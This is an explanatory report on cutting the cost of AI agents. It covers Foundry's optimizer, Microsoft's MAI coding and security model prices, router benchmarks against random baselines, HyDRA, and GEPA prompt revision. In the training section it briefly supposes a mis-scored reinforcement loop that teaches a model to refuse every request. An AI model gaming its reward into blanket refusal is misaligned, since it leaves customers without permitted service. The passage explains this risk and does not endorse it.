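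A team can also ask for a cheaper agent instead of a better one. It sets a quality floor, and the optimizer looks for cheaper combinations of model, instructions and other settings that stay above it. Suppose the shop's floor is 88 and the search gives these invented results:

| Configuration | Quality, out of 100 | Cost per order change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, current instructions | 91 | 6.0 cents |
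| Mid-sized model, revised instructions | 89 | 2.5 cents |
| Small model, revised instructions | 84 | 0.8 cents |

The shop could choose the mid-sized model and save 3.5 cents per order change, or $3,500 on 100,000 changes. But an average of 89 could include several changes to packed orders, so Microsoft also requires a cheaper candidate to pass every critical safety and business check and stay within limits on delay.

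The model router estimates the quality of each call, while this search measures complete tasks, so the search can detect small quality losses that add up over twelve calls. But it reacts more slowly than the router, because the shop has to rerun it when models or prices change.

Companies can use this search to match models to tasks, but the best result isn't always a mix of many small models. If no cheaper configuration reached 88, the shop would have a good reason to keep the frontier model for the whole job.

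### Training a model with the customer's own code

Unlike the changes described so far, Programmed Training, which is in public preview, modifies the model itself by updating its parameters, or weights. The customer writes the training loop, and Foundry runs it on its own graphics processors (GPUs).

One use is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The shop's loop might work like this:

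1. The model attempts a batch of order changes in a test copy of the order system.
2. The shop's code scores each attempt, for example by checking the final order and the sequence of tool calls.
3. The training software adjusts the weights in favour of the attempts that scored well.
4. The loop repeats with a new batch until the score on separate test orders stops improving.

Writing the loop lets the shop choose the tasks, the scoring and the stopping point, but the shop is also responsible for mistakes in the scoring. If the code took away points for changing a packed order and gave none for completing a valid change, the model could learn to refuse every request.

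Training is also harder to review than a new instruction. A developer can read two added sentences and delete them if they cause trouble, but can't tell what training did by looking at the millions of numbers it changed. The shop would have to judge the new model by its behaviour in tests and keep the old one available.

The QCon AI abstract recommends that most teams work on instructions, tools and skills rather than the harness or the model. The eligibility problem fits that advice, since a clearer instruction takes almost no effort to try. Training the model would make more sense for a task that is hard to explain in words, such as judging from a photo whether a customer has worn a coat, if the shop had thousands of examples its staff had already judged.

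## What Microsoft's own measurements show about price and quality

Before training a model, the clothing shop should check whether it can buy one that does the job cheaply enough. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents its new models as an affordable way to run agents around the clock. Microsoft's figures show large savings on common coding work, but they include a temporary discount. There is also a wide gap on one set of hard tasks that isn't visible in the average scores.

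### The November models

The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) describes new models for coding (MAI-Code-2 and MAI-Code-2-Flash), cybersecurity (MAI-Cyber-2-Flash), images (MAI-Image-2.7), spoken conversations (MAI-Realtime-1) and transcription (MAI-Transcribe-2).

According to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2 Flash*, Microsoft also tuned the smaller coding model into MAI-Work-Flash, which serves its Microsoft 365 products.

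The coding and security models matter most for agents. GitHub (2026) offers MAI-Code-2 on Copilot's paid plans and MAI-Code-2-Flash on both the paid and free plans. It charges for both models by use.

### MAI-Code-2 against two frontier models

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Code-2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Quality is the average pass rate on four coding benchmarks, and price is the average cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* notes that Microsoft ran the models in Copilot's command-line tool without subagents (helpers that an agent can start).

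*Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the pass rates and adds that the models ran at their maximum reasoning setting. The costs come from *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

| Model | Average pass rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-2 | 63.2% | $0.309 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $0.761 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $6.306 |

These numbers support Microsoft's ratios, which it rounds down slightly. But the results for each benchmark vary widely:

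| Benchmark | MAI-Code-2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | MAI-Code-2's score as a share of Opus 5.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | 107% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 106% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 93% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | 75% |

MAI-Code-2 beats the far more expensive Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks, and those wins offset most of its loss on SWE-Atlas. A ratio of pass rates also makes failures easy to overlook. On SWE-Atlas, MAI-Code-2 fails 57% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 fails 43%, so a team using MAI-Code-2 would have about a third more failures to deal with.

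Aleinikov describes SWE-Atlas as a test of complex work across a whole repository (a project's full collection of code), and GitHub recommends MAI-Code-2 for "repository-wide reasoning". A team with a large, old program should therefore test the model on that kind of work first. Microsoft also acknowledges that it hasn't yet tuned the model for very long agent tasks. The favourable figures are more credible because Microsoft published a poor result and a limitation alongside them.

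The cost ratio also depends on the reasoning setting, because customers pay for reasoning tokens. Microsoft's comparison doesn't cover running Opus 5.5 at a lower setting, which would probably cost less than $6.31 per task and might lose little quality on easy work.

The choice of harness may also favour Microsoft. Microsoft AI trained an earlier coding model directly in Copilot's harness, according to *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026). If it did the same with MAI-Code-2, the model was tested in the environment it was trained in. The results would still be useful to programmers who use Copilot, but they may not carry over to another harness.

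### When the discount ends

Microsoft calculated these costs at half price. MAI-Code-2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, according to Aleinikov. The list prices are $1 and $5.

The figures for MAI-Code-2-Flash also include a 50% discount. The model averaged 61.0% on the three benchmarks other than FrontierCode, compared with 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. 吴 gives MAI-Code-2-Flash's cost as 5.2 cents per task, which is 65% of Luna's and 20% of Haiku's.

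If the competitors' prices and the number of tokens per task stay the same, the end of the discount will change the comparisons considerably:

| Comparison of cost per task | With the discount | At list price |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 10% |
| MAI-Code-2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% | 81% |
| MAI-Code-2-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 40% |
| MAI-Code-2-Flash and GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 130% |

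MAI-Code-2 would still be far cheaper than Opus 5.5, but most of its advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol would disappear. MAI-Code-2-Flash would cost more than Luna, and its higher pass rate wouldn't fully make up for this, since each passed task would cost about 17 cents, compared with about 15 cents for Luna. A company planning its budget for late 2027 should therefore use the list prices.

### MAI-Cyber-2-Flash

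Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Cyber-2-Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a benchmark of finding real security flaws, at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* gives the scores as 92.3% and 91.5%. Microsoft rightly excluded 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data. On the remaining 813, the difference is six or seven tasks and could easily be chance.

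GPT-6 Astra also had half the reasoning budget. With an equal budget, it might have scored higher, but it would probably have cost more. The results therefore support a claim of similar quality at a much lower cost more strongly than a claim of higher quality.

The same comparison shows why the cost per task depends on more than the price per token. Microsoft lists MAI-Cyber-2-Flash at $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. It lists the larger competitor at $10, $1 and $50, exactly 100 times as much. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task would cost 1% as much with Microsoft's model, so a true figure close to 2% would mean that Microsoft's model used nearly twice as many tokens.

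TrustList notes that the published costs describe Microsoft's tests, not what a customer pays. Microsoft plans to offer the model only inside its own security products, starting in mid-December 2026.

### What changed in five months

Microsoft announced its first family of seven MAI models on 2 June 2026. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* lists a reasoning model (MAI-Thinking-1), a coding model (MAI-Code-1-Flash), two versions of the image model MAI-Image-2.5, a transcription model (MAI-Transcribe-1.5) and two versions of the speech model MAI-Voice-2. Microsoft claimed that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) called for neutral parties to replicate those results.

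The only coding model in the June family was small. Microsoft AI reported that it scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software changes, compared with 35.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model. By November, Microsoft was comparing MAI-Code-2 with some of the most capable commercial models.

Prices fell quickly at the cheaper end. The June and August prices below are Copilot's, from modelcompare.dev's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* and modelcompare.dev's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash*.

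| Model | Released in 2026 | List price per million input tokens | List price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | June | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | August | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| MAI-Code-2 | November | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| MAI-Cyber-2-Flash | November | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The August model cost just over a quarter as much per token as the June one. MAI-Code-2 costs more than either, but Microsoft intends it for harder work than the Flash models handle.

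### From the price of tokens to the cost of accepted work

In July, Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* urged companies to look for the best customer outcome per dollar. Price per token doesn't measure this, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Cost per task accounts for token use but not for the value of the result. A company that wants working software needs to know the cost per accepted result, which also includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

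Suppose the clothing shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs on its website. A programmer reviews each attempt and either accepts it or rejects it and has the agent start again. If an attempt costs *c*, a review costs *r* and the programmer accepts a share *p* of the attempts, the average cost per accepted fix is:

(*c* + *r*) ÷ *p*

This formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In this invented example, a cheap model costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a strong model costs $2.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time.

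| Human review per attempt | Cost per accepted fix, cheap model | Cost per accepted fix, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.67 | $2.50 |
| $3 | $5.67 | $6.25 |
| $4.40 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| $10 | $17.33 | $15.00 |

The cheap model is a better choice than the strong one only if a review costs less than $4.40. At $60 an hour, that pays for less than five minutes of a programmer's time. The price of the model matters less when people check an agent's work more carefully.

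Assuming independence favors the cheap model, because some bugs may be too hard for it. Suppose each model either always or never fixes a given bug, and the strong model can fix every bug the cheap one can. The shop tries the cheap model on 100 bugs and passes the 40 failures to the strong model, which fixes 20 of them. With $3 reviews, the shop pays $540 for 80 fixes, or $6.75 each. Using the strong model from the start would give the same 80 fixes for $6.25 each. The break-even cost of a review falls from $4.40 to $2.

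The type of task strongly affects which model is cheaper. With the first formula and Microsoft's four-benchmark averages, MAI-Code-2 at its promotional price costs less per passed task than Opus 5.5 unless a review costs more than about $180, or three hours of checking at $60 an hour. With the SWE-Atlas pass rates and the same costs per task, the break-even point is about $18, or 18 minutes of checking. These are rough estimates, since SWE-Atlas tasks may cost more than average and code that passes a benchmark may not satisfy a programmer.

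### What the figures suggest about routing

Microsoft's coding comparisons use one model for all the tasks, so they don't measure the savings from the model router. Microsoft advises the router's customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workloads.

The coding results suggest that a good router could be useful. Sending the Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks to MAI-Code-2 and the FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas tasks to Opus 5.5 would give an average pass rate of 67.8%, higher than either model achieves alone. If each model's cost per task were the same on every benchmark, the average cost would be $3.31, about half the cost of using Opus 5.5 for everything. A real router would make some mistakes, because it would have to recognise the kind of task from the request. It might also save less, because the tasks it sent to Opus 5.5 could be the most expensive ones.

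Microsoft has published figures for MDASH, a system of several agents that looks for security flaws and divides work in a similar way. In July, Microsoft added MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the predecessor of its new security model, to the system. The small model handled 90% of the tasks and passed the difficult ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model*. Microsoft expected costs to fall by 50%, and the combination scored 96% on the CyberGym benchmark.

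A saving of half is large, but it is less than one might expect when 90% of the tasks went to the small model. If all the tasks had been the same size and the small model had cost a tenth as much, the saving would have been 81%. The difficult tasks probably accounted for much of the bill, so the share of requests a router sends to a cheap model is a poor measure of how much money it saves.

### Outside tests and customers' results

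MAI-Code-2 had no independent benchmark results when Aleinikov reviewed it on 19 November. He noted that it was missing from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and that engineers on the forum Hacker News were waiting for independent results.

Outside tests confirm that Microsoft chose strong competitors for comparison. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its general index with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. But on the day Microsoft announced MAI-Code-2, GitHub added newer versions of both OpenAI models to Copilot. In early testing, GPT-6.2 Sol found nearly twice as many real problems in code reviews as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026). Customers choosing a model therefore need a comparison with the newer versions.

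Two of Microsoft's benchmarks are also out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classes Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 as legacy tests, and Artificial Analysis' current index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode 2.0 is private, which makes it harder for its tasks to end up in training data, and it grades a change on whether the project's maintainers would merge it. An independent result on that test would come closer to measuring accepted work.

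Microsoft also reports that in blind comparisons, 258 annotators preferred the look of MAI-Code-2's user interfaces to that of GPT-6.1 Sol's 64% of the time. This is useful evidence for a team that builds dashboards, a task Microsoft tuned the model for, but an attractive page can still contain faulty code.

The customers quoted in Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* had adapted the smaller coding model to their own work. A telecoms company reports that its custom version outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. The company prefers MAI-Code-2 for more complex work. Its experience supports matching models to tasks, but Microsoft chose the example and the company gives no scores.

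The other customer, which makes automated-driving software, trained MAI-Code-2-Flash on its past fixes for violations of a coding standard. The small model's fixes were ready to merge in 44% of the cases where fixes from the customer's frontier models had needed human rework, and they cost less than a tenth as much.

This is the closest of Microsoft's figures to a cost per accepted result, but the choice of cases favours the small model. The frontier models had already fallen short on every case, and a second attempt by the same models might have fixed some of them. The small model could also fail on cases that the frontier models had handled well. To find out which is cheaper overall, Microsoft would have to run both on the same random sample of violations and record how many fixes its engineers merged and how much time they spent on reviews and repairs.

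## What controlled experiments show about routing and automatic revision

Since 2024, many teams have tested whether routers help by giving them the same tasks as their competitors, and at least three of these experiments include the router in Foundry. Using most routers costs much less than sending every request to the most expensive model, but few routers do better than choosing at random between two good models. Programs that rewrite an agent's instructions have shown larger gains, although small tests can exaggerate these gains.

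### How researchers test a router

Suppose the clothing shop collects 100 past customer messages and runs a cheap model and a strong one on all of them. Both models succeed on 50 messages, only the strong one on 30, only the cheap one on ten, and neither on the last ten. With invented prices, the shop could get these results:

| Policy | Messages solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model for everything | 60 | $1.00 |
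| Strong model for everything (best single model) | 80 | $9.00 |
| Coin toss between the two | 70 | $5.00 |
| Perfect chooser | 90 | $3.40 |

Researchers plot such results with cost on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. The shop can reach any point on the straight line between the two models without a router, by sending a random share of the messages to each. A router that solved 72 messages for $5 would save almost half the cost of the strong model, but it would solve only two more messages than random assignment at the same cost.

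The perfect chooser, or oracle, uses the strong model only where that model alone succeeds. Nobody can build one, because it has to know the results in advance. Luck also inflates its score, since a model that usually fails on a message may succeed in the one run the researcher recorded. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for this luck and still finds that a perfect chooser would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model, or match that model's quality at 85% lower cost. So a router could gain a great deal if it could predict which model would succeed.

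### Early routers

RouteLLM, from 2024, was trained on people's preferences between chatbots' answers and chose between a strong model and a weak one. Its developers said that it could cut costs by more than half without compromising quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that this describes its best results. RouteLLM cut costs by 73% (a factor of 3.66) on a test of conversation, but only by 33% (1.49) on school mathematics and 29% (1.41) on exam questions. On the mathematics test, it scored about 87% as high as GPT-4, its strong model.

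Microsoft Research also developed a router, Hybrid LLM, which predicts how difficult a request is and chooses between a small model and a large one. BEST-Route, a 2025 successor, also sets how many answers to request from the chosen model, because the best of several cheap answers can be as good as one expensive answer.

RouterBench (2024) gave researchers a common test with more than 405,000 recorded results. Its developers tried several learned routers on it, and none beat a random mix of the most cost-effective models, according to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 study found the same problem in commercial products.

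### Foundry's router against a random choice

Wang and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, covering coding, mathematics, office work, tool use and other subjects. On 25 and 26 August 2026, they sent each question to each router and recorded which model the router picked. They then ran that model themselves to measure every router's costs and answers in the same way.

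The baseline was a random choice between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the shares adjusted until the mix cost as much as the router. None of the 14 settings beat this mix. Foundry's router had no Google models in its pool, so a fairer comparison for it is a random mix of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Foundry router mode | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions | Against Luna and Sol at random | Against Flash and Opus at random |
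|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72.8% | $15.69 | 5.1 points worse (± 2.5) | 8.4 points worse (± 2.6) |
| Quality | 79.3% | $52.09 | 1.3 points worse (± 1.7) | 2.2 points worse (± 1.9) |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. In Quality mode, the router did about as well as the OpenAI mix. In Balanced mode, the default, it did clearly worse, and a company could have got better answers for the same money by choosing models at random.

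The choice of models explains most of this. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so almost any split of the questions between the two gave good results. In Balanced mode, Foundry's router spread the questions over 13 of its 21 available models. Each model that costs more than another of equal quality gives a router another bad option. Wang and colleagues calculated that, even if it knew each question's difficulty perfectly, a router with a larger pool would score at most one point higher than a router with the two best-chosen models.

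Routers' choices also depend little on how difficult a question is. Wang and colleagues measured this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that harder questions always go to more capable models and 0 means no relationship. Foundry's router scored 0.10 in Balanced mode and 0.18 in Quality mode, and no commercial router scored above 0.20.

This may follow from what developers ask routers to do. A standard model of test results gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *d*. The chance of a correct answer is *σ*(*θ* − *d*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is therefore:

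*σ*(*θ*_strong − *d*) − *σ*(*θ*_weak − *d*)

Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one 0. On a question of difficulty 1, halfway between them, the strong model succeeds 73% of the time and the weak one 27%, a gain of 46 percentage points. The gain is only four points on a very easy question (difficulty −3), which both models nearly always get right, and on a very hard one (difficulty 5), which both nearly always get wrong. A router that maximises correct answers per dollar should therefore send questions of middling difficulty to the strong model.

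Wang and colleagues think users would still want the better model to attempt the hardest questions, and they propose a scoring method that rewards this. They admit that this is a judgement about what users want. Whether it holds for the shop depends on whether a strong model's failed attempt is worth anything. If a strong model can't resolve a difficult complaint, it might call an employee, while a weak one might invent a policy.

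They also built a router that sends harder questions to Opus 5, and it scored no better than their random mix. This result is discouraging, but it makes their criticism more credible because they had no winning product to promote. Their difficulty predictor worked fairly well on the kinds of question it had trained on, scoring 0.59 on the same scale, but the score fell to 0.12 when they left a whole category out of its training. A router trained on programming and mathematics may therefore be poor at predicting which clothing returns are difficult.

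The study has limits that matter for Foundry's customers. Each question was a single message without tool definitions, while an agent's calls include tools and a long record. Benchmark questions may also differ from a company's own requests. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per question, and they did so before Microsoft enlarged the pool and added new controls at Ignite. The shop could still use the result by restricting the router to two good models and comparing its choices with a random split of the shop's own messages between them.

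### The router in GitHub Copilot

Microsoft has tested another router in far more detail. GitHub Copilot's automatic setting originally picked models largely by spare capacity, but for chat in Visual Studio Code the choice now also depends on the request. Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues built the system at Microsoft and describe it in *HyDRA* (2026).

HyDRA reads the user's message and predicts how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it needs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate file lists every model's ability in the same four areas. For each model, HyDRA adds up the areas in which the model falls short:

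shortfall(*m*) = Σ *w*ₖ · max(0, *r*ₖ − *c*ₘ,ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the ability the request needs in area *k*, *c*ₘ,ₖ is model *m*'s ability in that area and *w*ₖ is the area's weight. HyDRA then picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a set tolerance. Suppose a request needs 0.7 in debugging, and a small model has 0.5 but is strong enough in the other areas. With a weight of 1, its shortfall is 0.2, so it would qualify with a tolerance of 0.24 but not with 0.05. Extra ability in code generation can't make up for weak debugging, because the formula counts only deficits.

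Garg and colleagues tested HyDRA on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Policy | Problems solved | Saving compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for everything | 74.2% | – |
| HyDRA, tolerance 0.24 | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex for everything | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini for everything | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| Perfect chooser | 86.2% | – |

The headline result is a saving of 54% relative to Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model in the pool, with almost no loss of quality. But a team that used GPT-5.3 Codex for everything would have saved slightly more and solved only three fewer problems out of 500. Most of the saving came from a good, cheaper model being available, which a team could have discovered with one ordinary comparison.

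In another test, several routers, including Foundry's, chose from the same three models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2), which removes the problem of different pools. Garg and colleagues didn't compare the routers with a random mix of models, but the comparison can be calculated from their figures. GPT-5.2 solved 73.2% of the problems, and GPT-5-mini solved 57.4% at 90.1% lower cost. The last column below shows what percentage a random mix of these two would solve at the same cost as each router.

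| Router | Problems solved | Saving compared with GPT-5.2 | Random mix at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Pro, careful setting | 72.0% | 15.6% | 70.5% |
| HyDRA, careful setting | 70.8% | 16.2% | 70.4% |
| HyDRA, cheaper setting | 66.0% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Foundry router, Quality | 65.0% | 36.3% | 66.8% |
| Foundry router, Balanced | 59.6% | 66.2% | 61.6% |

HyDRA did about half a point better than chance, and Foundry's router did about two points worse. On 500 problems, differences this small could easily be luck. By the same calculation, on a much larger test of 8,040 real Copilot requests, HyDRA matched a random mix of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4-mini at one setting and beat it by 0.3 points at another. These results are consistent with what Wang and colleagues found on quite different tasks.

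HyDRA's more distinctive advantage is that it can use new models immediately. Most learned routers associate requests with particular models, so their developers must retrain them when the pool changes. With HyDRA, Microsoft adds a model by entering its price and abilities in the file. In one test, Garg and colleagues added a mid-priced model, and quality rose from 98.1% to 98.5% of the perfect chooser's. It fell to 95.7% when they removed Claude Haiku 4.5. Over four months at GitHub, Microsoft added six models and removed three without retraining. But the abilities in the file come from public benchmarks, so a model whose benchmark scores overstate its ability would receive requests it can't handle.

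Microsoft also compared HyDRA with its previous system in a 14-day trial with nearly a million users in each group. With HyDRA, the median response finished 6.4% sooner, the error rate per turn fell by 17.7% and the cost per model request fell by 2.3%. Users sent slightly more messages, so total cost stayed about the same. Garg and colleagues estimate that HyDRA saves 7–20% compared with using the leading model for everyone.

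The trial is the best evidence here from everyday use. It found no significant harm in the measures Microsoft tracked, which include speed, errors and how often people return, but not whether the code was correct. The number of messages would also rise if a programmer had to ask again because a cheap model misunderstood.

### Simple routers keep up with complicated ones

Other studies compare the methods inside routers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, ran ten routers on 21 sets of questions with 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects their average scores for a pool of 20 small models:

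| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among all 20 models | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.9 |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen afterwards | 73.1 |
| Perfect chooser | 91.6 |

Four routers scored between 70.3 and 71.9, although their designs differ greatly. Avengers, the best, trains no neural network and only groups similar questions, then sends each group to the model that did best on it in training. It scored about as well as picking one model for each set of questions, so it probably gains most from recognising the subject and little from judging the individual question. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, Avengers chose one of them only about a quarter of the time.

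With a second pool of 13 leading models, the best routers scored up to 4% higher than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers, including Hybrid LLM, couldn't save money without losing quality. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports the same pattern for 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On RouterBench, the top 15 methods were within 0.23 percentage points of each other. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar past questions and uses the model that did best on them, did about as well as the most elaborate ones. The study concludes that routers learn which models are generally good, but not which model will get a particular question right. Changes to the training helped only a little,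 so the text of a question may not contain enough information to predict which model will answer it correctly.

A simple router doesn't have to rely on hand-written rules, though. *Auto Routing Benchmark*, from the gateway software company LiteLLM, compares two of the company's own routers. One sorts requests by meaning, and the other scores their complexity with fixed rules. Both cut costs by about 58%, but the first answered 82 of 90 questions correctly and the second 71. LiteLLM also shuffled the routing decisions at random while keeping the cost the same. The router that sorts by meaning did significantly better than the shuffled version, but the rule-based router did not. This is a small test by a vendor, but the shuffled control makes it more informative than most vendors' benchmarks, and LiteLLM published a result unfavorable to one of its own products.

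No single ranking of routers is likely to hold for every kind of task. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tested four open-source routers on four benchmarks, and the order of two of them reversed between general questions and tool use. An average over benchmarks hides this reversal, so the router with the best average may be wrong for a particular customer. This also applies to *RouterArena* (2025), a public comparison that included Foundry's router when it could choose only OpenAI models. Microsoft has since changed the pool of models so much that its ranking from that comparison is of little use to customers today.

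### Routing the steps of a long task

Most of these studies route one question at a time, but an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests routing across such dependent steps, using 970 model calls from 520 tasks that include software repair and tool use.

Yang and colleagues began with tasks that a strong model had completed. In the tasks with several steps, they replaced the model for one step with a cheaper one and ran the rest of the task again. If the agent still succeeded without extra steps, they recorded that the cheaper model was good enough for that step and moved on to the next one. This method shows whether a saving at one step harms the final result, which a test of separate questions can't show. It needs many runs, and because it used only tasks that the strong model had completed, it can't show how a router would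 handle the hardest ones.

When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, to choose which steps needed stronger models, it identified only seven of the 147 software-repair steps that needed the strongest group. Every software-repair task failed with its choices. Of the policies they tested, a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, gave the best balance of cost and success after being trained on their recorded steps. This suggests that records of which model succeeded at which step would be more useful to the shop than a frontier model's assessment of which steps are difficult.

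Another approach is to choose all the models in advance. In *Planner-as-Router* (2026), the program that divides a job into steps also assigns a model to each step, so it can give a strong model to any step that many others depend on. This cut costs by 44% compared with using the frontier model everywhere, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. A fixed rule did equally well at about the same cost. Its name, "sink-frontier", suggests that it reserves the frontier model for the steps where the workflow ends. A company with a predictable workflow could write such a rule quickly.

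Microsoft's competitors are selling routers for agents too. On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare announced a router that weighs the expected quality of an answer against its cost (*Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, 2026). The router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026). In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, and it cost a third as much.

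This result is good only if the router does better than randomly splitting requests between a cheap model and Opus 5.5 at the same total cost. Suppose the cheap model costs 5% as much as Opus. A random split costing a third as much as Opus alone would then send about 30% of requests to Opus, and it would lose ten points if the cheap model trailed Opus by about 14. Cloudflare's router therefore beats the random split only if the gap between the models is larger than that. In the August test by Wang and colleagues, the gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points, although it may be much wider on Cloudflare's tasks.

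InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether the router would still detect how much is at stake in a request late in a long session. After twenty messages about a disputed order for 400 uniforms, a hotel might write "fine, do that", and a router that processed only this message could select the weakest model to handle a refund of thousands of dollars.

LiteLLM found this weakness in its own classifier and now lets it read earlier messages. On 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, giving one classifier the last three user messages instead of one raised the number of tasks the agent solved from 14 to 16, but also raised the cost by 44%, from $12.86 to $18.58. With a better classifier that saw only one message, the agent also solved 16 tasks, for $14.34. Claude Opus 5 alone solved 16 for $19.74. With so few tasks, a score of 16 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 53%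 to 92%, so the test can't establish that these options are equally good.

The router in Cursor, a programming tool, uses recent conversation and tool calls as well as the current message. HyDRA chooses a model at the start of a conversation and normally reconsiders only after the system has shortened or summarised the record. This preserves the discount on stored text, about 90% at each later step, but HyDRA can't react if an easy conversation becomes difficult. Foundry's router reads the whole conversation and can change models, so it might do better with the hotel's last message. None of these experiments tested whether it does, and none tested Foundry's session affinity or per-request controls.

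### Rewriting an agent's instructions from feedback

Automatic revision has a clearer record of success than routing. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a program that improves a model's prompt, or instructions. GEPA runs the model on a few tasks, then has a language model read what happened, including the errors, explain the failures and propose a new prompt. It keeps several prompts that each do best on different tasks, so that it can build on their strengths. Foundry's Agent Optimizer works in a similar way.

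The experiment compared GEPA with GRPO and MIPROv2 on six tasks. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights based mainly on a numerical score for each attempt. GEPA did 6% better than GRPO on average, and up to 20% better, with as little as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. At that ratio, GEPA would need fewer than 700 attempts where GRPO used 24,000. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by more than 10%.

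This is probably because words carry more information than a score. A score of zero for an order change shows only that the attempt failed. The trace shows that the agent changed the order before checking whether the warehouse had packed it, and a model can turn this into a new instruction. For the shop, 700 attempts with twelve model calls each would still mean 8,400 calls, plus those for reading the traces, but it could run them in a day and read the resulting instructions before using them.

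These results are weaker evidence of how well a new prompt carries over to other work. One of GEPA's largest reported gains was 12 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so it solved fewer than four more problems. Competition problems also resemble each other and have definite answers, but a shop's customers change what they ask for, and the right answer may depend on a policy that nobody wrote down. A prompt that did well in tests could therefore fail later, as some of Agent Optimizer's candidates have.

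GEPA's success makes Microsoft's approach plausible, but it doesn't show how much Agent Optimizer improves a typical agent. To measure that, researchers would have to run Agent Optimizer on several companies' agents and compare the old and new versions on later conversations. They should also include a version that a developer revised by hand for the same number of hours.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

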